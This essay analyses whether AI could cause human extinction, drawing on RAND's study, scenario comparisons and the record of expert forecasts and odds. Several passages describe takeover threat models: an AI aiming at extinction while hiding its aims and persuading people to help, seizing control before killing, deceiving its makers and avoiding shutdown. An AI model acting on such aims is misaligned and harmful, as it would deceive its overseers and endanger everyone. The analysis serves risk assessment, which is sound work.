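*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025 by the American research institute RAND, examines whether an AI could kill everyone and leaves aside whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, a scientist who proposed the study, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat.

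The team examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the planet.

- They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. The world has more than 12,000 warheads, but people are too numerous and widely scattered to target directly, and the smoke and fallout would probably leave survivors.
- They could not rule out extinction through disease. Even a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A combination of pathogens might come closer to killing everyone, but an AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
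- They concluded that enough of certain powerful greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable, which might disprove their hypothesis. But they could not see how AI would be instrumental in bringing this about, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

To cause human extinction, an AI would have to aim at it, control the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running without human maintenance. Vermeer's team concluded that an AI lacking any of these would fail, although developers might create one with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

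Readers can test other scenarios against these four conditions. *AI 2027* gives Consensus-1 a robot economy and great skill at persuasion before it decides to kill people, so it meets all four. The plausibility of the attack therefore depends heavily on the earlier part of the story. Critch and Tsimerman's unintended famine doesn't meet the first condition, because nobody aims at extinction. RAND's conclusion that extinction requires intent applies to the three threats it studied, which did not include that famine or the gradual poisoning in substrate-needs convergence.

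The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on these dangers, also objects to the choice of threats. Its *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) argues that an advanced AI need not limit itself to three methods that people have thought of. This argument is a fair reason not to treat the study as proof of safety. But pointing to unknown methods adds no evidence that extinction could happen, so the argument supports the possibility of extinction more than its plausibility.

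The group's stronger objection is that an AI could take control first without having to kill everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population. The bombing was not the only cause, since the country had been fighting an invading army for five days, but conquerors usually win long before they have killed most of their opponents. An AI with lasting control could then take as long as it liked. Permanent disempowerment is therefore easier to explain than extinction, which would still require the AI to want people dead or to let them die.

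RAND's team also considered combinations of methods. Survivors of one disaster would be more vulnerable to the next, so an attack that failed to kill everyone might still lead to extinction. Studying each method separately is therefore less reassuring.

### Five tests for three scenarios

The table applies the same standards to a violent future (the race ending of *AI 2027*), a gradual one (gradual disempowerment) and a peaceful one (Lovelock's *Novacene*). "Strong" means the available evidence or reasoning supports the scenario on that point, "partial" means it supports only some of it, and "weak" means there is little support.

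A scenario is internally consistent if its parts fit together, which cross-impact analysis can help to check. A known mechanism is a process that researchers have observed or can explain. Precedent depends on which past cases seem similar enough to count. The last test is whether the scenario explains why the people affected would fail to prevent the outcome. According to *Extinction of the human species*, people would go extinct only if their ability to learn about the threat and respond to it fell short.

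| Test | *AI 2027*, race ending | Gradual disempowerment | Lovelock's *Novacene* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal consistency | Strong: an AI with alien goals gains power, then removes people who are in its way | Strong: several checks on institutions weaken together because all depend on human labour | Partial: machines need organic life at first, but Lovelock accepts that they might replace it |
| Known mechanism | Partial: AI systems have evaded restrictions in tests, but none has shown the abilities of Agent-5 | Strong: employers already replace workers with cheaper machines, though machine culture is more speculative | Partial: plants help to cool the Earth, but machines could use reflective covers |
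| Physical feasibility | Partial: machines cover the Earth by 2035, while Binder's growth rates point to around 2040 even if they could do all work by 2028 | Strong: people can lose influence without any large increase in energy or land use | Strong: living things already do the cooling |
| Precedent | Weak: no machine has taken over a country | Partial: some oil-rich states depend less on their citizens, but none can manage without them | Partial: people preserve useful species, though the wild ancestor of cattle died out |
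| Response of those affected | Partial: a surprise attack leaves little time, but Buterin doubts that defenders would lack similar technology | Partial: competition may defeat those who resist, but Jedlička expects a stronger reaction and nobody has measured it | Weak: Lovelock expects peace because each side needs the other, which may not last |

The tests do not matter equally, so adding up a scenario's marks would be a mistake. A scenario that breaks a physical law cannot happen, however well it does on the other tests. A lack of precedent counts much less against a scenario, since the first machines able to replace people would have no exact precedent.

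Gradual disempowerment scores highest partly because it involves the fewest assumptions. Its scores cover only the loss of human influence. A version in which machines go on to convert the biosphere would also need explanations of why they would seek so much land, how their industry grew fast enough to use it, and why nobody could stop them.

Lovelock's peaceful future is not clearly more plausible than the violent one. It is physically easier to achieve because the biosphere already exists, but machines would have only a temporary reason to preserve the biosphere. Better evidence that machines would keep needing living things, or would value them for their own sake, would strengthen the case for this future more than further description of how peaceful it might be.

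## How reliable are forecasts over decades, and what odds do experts give?

A plausible scenario may still be very unlikely, so readers often want odds as well. Several groups of experts have estimated the chance that AI will wipe out humanity or permanently disempower it. Nobody can check those estimates for decades, but we can already check forecasts made from the 1960s to the 1990s and some short-range forecasts about AI.

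### Why old forecasts teach so little

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to find out how accurate forecasts of ten years or more had been. He worked for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-maker that makes such forecasts about its own work. He searched for earlier studies and commissioned a new one, but learned little from any of them.

Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 was that reliable weather forecasts would arrive between 1972 and 1988, but it didn't define "reliable". Others are precise but hard to check. A 1980 forecast was that 400 cities would have over a million people in 2000, but the new study found figures only for other years. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and there was usually no simple method to compare their forecasts with, so a correct forecast might have been an easy one.

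Most forecasters also had little reason to be careful, because nobody planned to check their work. Even when one group did better than another, the studies couldn't show why. Muehlhauser doubted how much the results would apply to the different kinds of forecast a grant-maker needs.

Long-range forecasts about machines have similar faults. Moravec predicted robots with general human competence between 2030 and 2040, but he gave no probability, and people could argue for years about whether a particular robot qualified.

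*The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, lists 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright asked eight experts to rate these forecasts, and Muehlhauser (2017) reports that the panel judged about 45% of them accurate. The forecasts of cheap worldwide communication and widespread use of computers in business did best, while those of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives did worst.

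Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. That wording is ambiguous, but they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would bet at even money, give or take a factor of five. Muehlhauser points out that this range allows a probability of up to 83%, so Kahn and Wiener must have thought the first 100 innovations were more likely still.

Such overconfidence worsens a forecaster's Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave each of the 100 innovations a 90% chance would have averaged 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 anyone would get by always answering 50%.

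### What experts could see 25 years ahead

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues ran the most careful test of long-range forecasts, reported in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. They asked 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged how likely various borders were to change. The last forecasts came due in 2022.

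The table gives average Brier scores. "Generalists" are well-educated forecasters who did not specialise in the subject. The base-rate method gives every country or border the same probability, equal to the share that changed, which no forecaster knew at the time.

| Subject | Years ahead | Experts | Generalists | Base-rate method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
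| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Experts on nuclear weapons predicted which countries would become declared nuclear powers better than generalists did, even over 25 years. On average they gave a 72% chance to the countries that became declared nuclear powers and 9% to those that didn't, while generalists gave 52% and 13%. Experts on borders had no advantage over generalists in their own field. Tetlock and colleagues think this may be because the engineering needed for a bomb is better understood than the politics of secession. Averaging many people's forecasts also helped, most of all over 25 years.

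These results are encouraging but fragile. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers in the period, so the experts' advantage depends on few events. That advantage remained when the forecasts were rescored as if Iran had built a bomb. The researchers also chose subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance.

Some questions about machine industry, such as how much land solar farms will cover in 25 years, resemble the nuclear ones because physics and engineering limit the answers. Whether governments will still control that industry is more like a question about borders, and expertise may help much less with it.

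### How forecasts about AI have done

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote *AI 2027*, estimate that AI advanced in 2025 at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. But the best score on a coding test in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%, and AI sped up AI research less than they had expected. The leading American companies were at most about two months apart, not the predicted three to nine.

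The 65% figure depends partly on how they combined the results. A simple average of the 15 numerical predictions gives 75%, but seven of these concern computing power, which they consider less informative than AI's abilities. In July 2026 they raised their overall figure from 65% to about 75%.

In the story, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, and at 75%, between about August 2027 and the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow down, which would move the 65% range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

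A single speed is a crude summary because it assumes that events will follow the story's order, only more slowly. The predictions for 2025 were also among the easiest to make, and correct revenue predictions are not evidence that an AI would later deceive its makers or want the land people live on.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* also predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of the essay's main predictions. It rates three as on track, four as still open or too early to judge, and one as clearly wrong, the prediction that open-source AI models would fade.

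Larger groups have predicted AI's test scores better than its effects in the wider world. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses the forecasts of 421 volunteers, most of whom were early in their AI careers and worried about catastrophe. Their median forecast for the best AI score on a set of very hard mathematics problems was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They underestimated AI's performance on cybersecurity tasks, expecting 62% when the result was 82%. They also expected three leading AI companies to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion.

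Over a year of results, volunteers who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so the results couldn't show which group had the better long-range view.

More established forecasters have underestimated AI too. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-range questions, estimated the risks facing humanity. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. According to FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the experts had given this an 8.6% chance of happening by 2025, and the superforecasters 2.3%.

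FRI found no clear link between participants' accuracy on short-range questions and the odds they gave for long-range disasters, so people who underestimate AI's progress don't necessarily underestimate its dangers.

### A date for what?

Forecasters may also disagree because they are predicting different things. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), distinguishes three targets. "Capability" means a system with a given ability exists, perhaps only inside the company that built it. "Deployment" means the ability has become part of widely used products. "Societal transformation" begins when the ability measurably changes jobs, productivity or security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

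The gaps between these dates can be long. American manufacturing became much more productive only two to four decades after it first adopted electricity. AI could spread faster. ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months, but signing up for a chatbot is much easier than rebuilding a factory.

Even small changes in wording can move a date by decades. In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the median AI researcher gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date should not be much later than the first. Sarma and colleagues suggest that automating occupations also requires deployment, but the survey told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. (Language models drafted most of the RAND review,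 and people checked and revised it.)

The 69-year difference matters for the biosphere. Binder's growth rates imply that machine industry could release enough heat to warm the planet by 2 °C about 11 to 15 years after full automation. That would be around 2060 counting from 2047, or around 2130 counting from 2116. Both dates assume that robots take over all work as soon as they can.

Forecasts also change quickly. In the 2022 survey, the median date for machines that can do every task was 2060. In the survey a year later, it was 2047. Sarma and colleagues consider the general shift towards earlier dates more reliable than any particular year. But forecasters influence one another, as scenario writers do, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

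### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can help bring about the future it describes. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling regularly. The semiconductor industry later used this trend to plan its research, and Moore said it had become more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep up. Sarma and colleagues expect forecasts of AGI to work similarly, because optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may bring AGI sooner.

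A warning can have the opposite effect, as in Jedlička's social singularity. Suppose a catastrophe has a 30% chance if governments do nothing and a 5% chance if they agree on limits. A forecaster who thinks an agreement is as likely as not would put the overall risk at 17.5%. If the forecast frightens governments into an agreement, the risk falls to 5%, and later readers may think the forecaster exaggerated.

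Conditional forecasts reduce this problem by giving separate figures, here 30% without limits and 5% with them. Sarma and colleagues recommend them because governments can also use them to see how much a decision would change the odds. But forecasters can check only one of the two figures against events. If governments agree on limits, nobody will find out whether the 30% was right.

### The odds that experts give

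AI Impacts surveys researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. In its tournament, FRI asked about narrower outcomes with a deadline. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), FRI had 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics discuss their differences for eight weeks.

| Survey and date | What is the chance of this? | Who answered | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
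| AI Impacts, 2022 | Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species | 149 AI researchers | 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes the same outcome | 162 AI researchers | 10% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Future AI advances cause the same outcome | Some of 2,778 AI researchers | 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes the same outcome | Some of 2,778 AI researchers | 10% |
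| AI Impacts, 2023 | Future AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | Some of 2,778 AI researchers | 5% |
| FRI tournament, 2022 | AI causes human extinction, or leaves fewer than 5,000 people, by 2100 | AI experts / superforecasters | 3% / 0.38% |
| FRI tournament, 2022 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | AI experts / superforecasters | 12% / 2.13% |
| *Roots of Disagreement*, 2023 | AI causes extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100 | 11 concerned people / 11 sceptics | 20% / 0.12% |

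The AI Impacts answers are inconsistent. Extinction because people cannot control AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI, so it cannot be more likely than extinction caused by AI in general. Yet the median for the narrower outcome was twice as high in both years. Different people answered each version, but the pattern resembles the conjunction fallacy. These medians are therefore uncertain by at least a factor of two.

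The medians also hide wide disagreement. The average answer to the first question in 2023 was about 16%, three times the median, because a minority gave very high odds. Only about 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part, and they may have been unusually interested in the subject.

In FRI's tournament, AI experts thought extinction about eight times as likely as superforecasters did. Their forecasts did not converge after months of discussion, even with rewards for persuasive arguments. People who already worry about AI may be more likely to become experts on its risks, which would raise the experts' estimate. Superforecasters may give too much weight to the fact that no technology has wiped out humanity so far.

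The superforecasters' underestimate of AI's progress explains little of the gap. Even if they had given powerful AI only a 50% chance of arriving by 2100, raising that to 100% and changing nothing else would have doubled their 0.38% to 0.76%, still far below the experts' 3%. Most of the disagreement must be about what such AI would do and whether people could stop it.

The two groups in *Roots of Disagreement* gave much closer forecasts when asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes, including a large fall in population or well-being. The concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. Many sceptics therefore saw a substantial risk of serious trouble from AI eventually, but not this century.

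Hardly any surveys ask about the biosphere. Those in the table don't, and they also leave out most forms of human marginalisation. The AI Impacts questions combine severe disempowerment with extinction, so someone who answers 5% might be thinking of either. The tournament counted only deaths or a very small surviving population. The machine rule and slow population decline described in "Loss of control" would not count as a disaster under either of the tournament's questions. The published odds therefore cannot show how likely people are to survive but become few or powerless.

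### What can a 3% chance of extinction mean?

A 3% forecast of human extinction expresses how strongly someone believes it will happen, not a measured frequency. If a weather forecaster often gives a 3% chance of rain, we can check those forecasts by seeing whether it rains on about three in every 100 of those days. We can't check extinction forecasts this way, because extinction can happen only once and nobody would be left to compare the forecast with the outcome.

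Humanity's survival to 2100 would also do little to show whether the superforecasters or the experts had judged the risk better. The superforecasters gave survival a 99.62% chance and the experts 97%, so it would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.03. The Mathematical Olympiad result favoured the experts by a factor of almost four, but it concerned AI's ability rather than its danger.

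Tetlock and colleagues had the same difficulty judging forecasts of nuclear war. In 1997, their experts on nuclear weapons gave an average chance of 11% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, and the other forecasters gave 18%. Nobody did, so the experts scored better. But even if the true risk had been 5% a year, the chance of no nuclear attack in those 25 years would have been 28%. The researchers calculate that an attack before 2007 would have left the experts with the worse score.

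Forecasters' general outlook also strongly affected their answers. Those who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile gave much higher odds of nuclear war over the next century (a correlation of 0.77). Odds of an AI catastrophe may likewise depend heavily on whether the forecaster thinks institutions usually cope with new dangers.

Such odds can still help with decisions. Among 8.3 billion people, a 0.38% chance of extinction means about 32 million expected deaths, and a 3% chance means about 250 million. Either figure would justify serious spending on prevention if the spending worked. The difference between them matters more for drastic measures, such as a long ban on advanced AI, which would also delay its benefits.

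### Questions that come due sooner

Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasters concentrate on intermediate milestones, which would give them a record to learn from. A milestone helps settle a disagreement only if the two sides give it different odds. If people who fear machine rule give an event a 40% chance and sceptics give it 10%, its occurrence would multiply the odds that the worried side is right by four. Three such events, if they were independent, would multiply those odds by 64. Someone who had given the worried view a 1% chance of being right should then raise that to about 39%.

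Participants in *Roots of Disagreement* struggled to find good milestones, meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their minds. The best one was whether independent testers would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. FRI estimated that the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups.

Questions about marginalisation and the biosphere may need to run longer. The table gives some examples, with thresholds chosen for illustration.

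| Question | What a "yes" would support | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Will data centres use more than 2,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, about twice the IEA's forecast? | Machine industry can grow much faster than planners expect | Whether it still serves people |
| Will labour's share of American income fall below 55% by 2032? | Machines are replacing workers across the economy | Whether people keep their influence in other ways |
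| Will any country let AI systems own property by 2035? | Machines could gain wealth of their own, as in Critch and Tsimerman's unintended famine | Whether voters could reverse the law |
| Will the world lose more than 5% of its forest between 2025 and 2035, about five times the recent rate? | Pressure on the biosphere is rising sharply | Whether machine industry or farming took the land |

Forecasters would also need to choose their data sources in advance to avoid the problem Muehlhauser found with the million-person cities. For forests, they could use the assessment that the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization publishes every five years. They would still have to decide what to do if the organization changed its definition of a forest before 2035.
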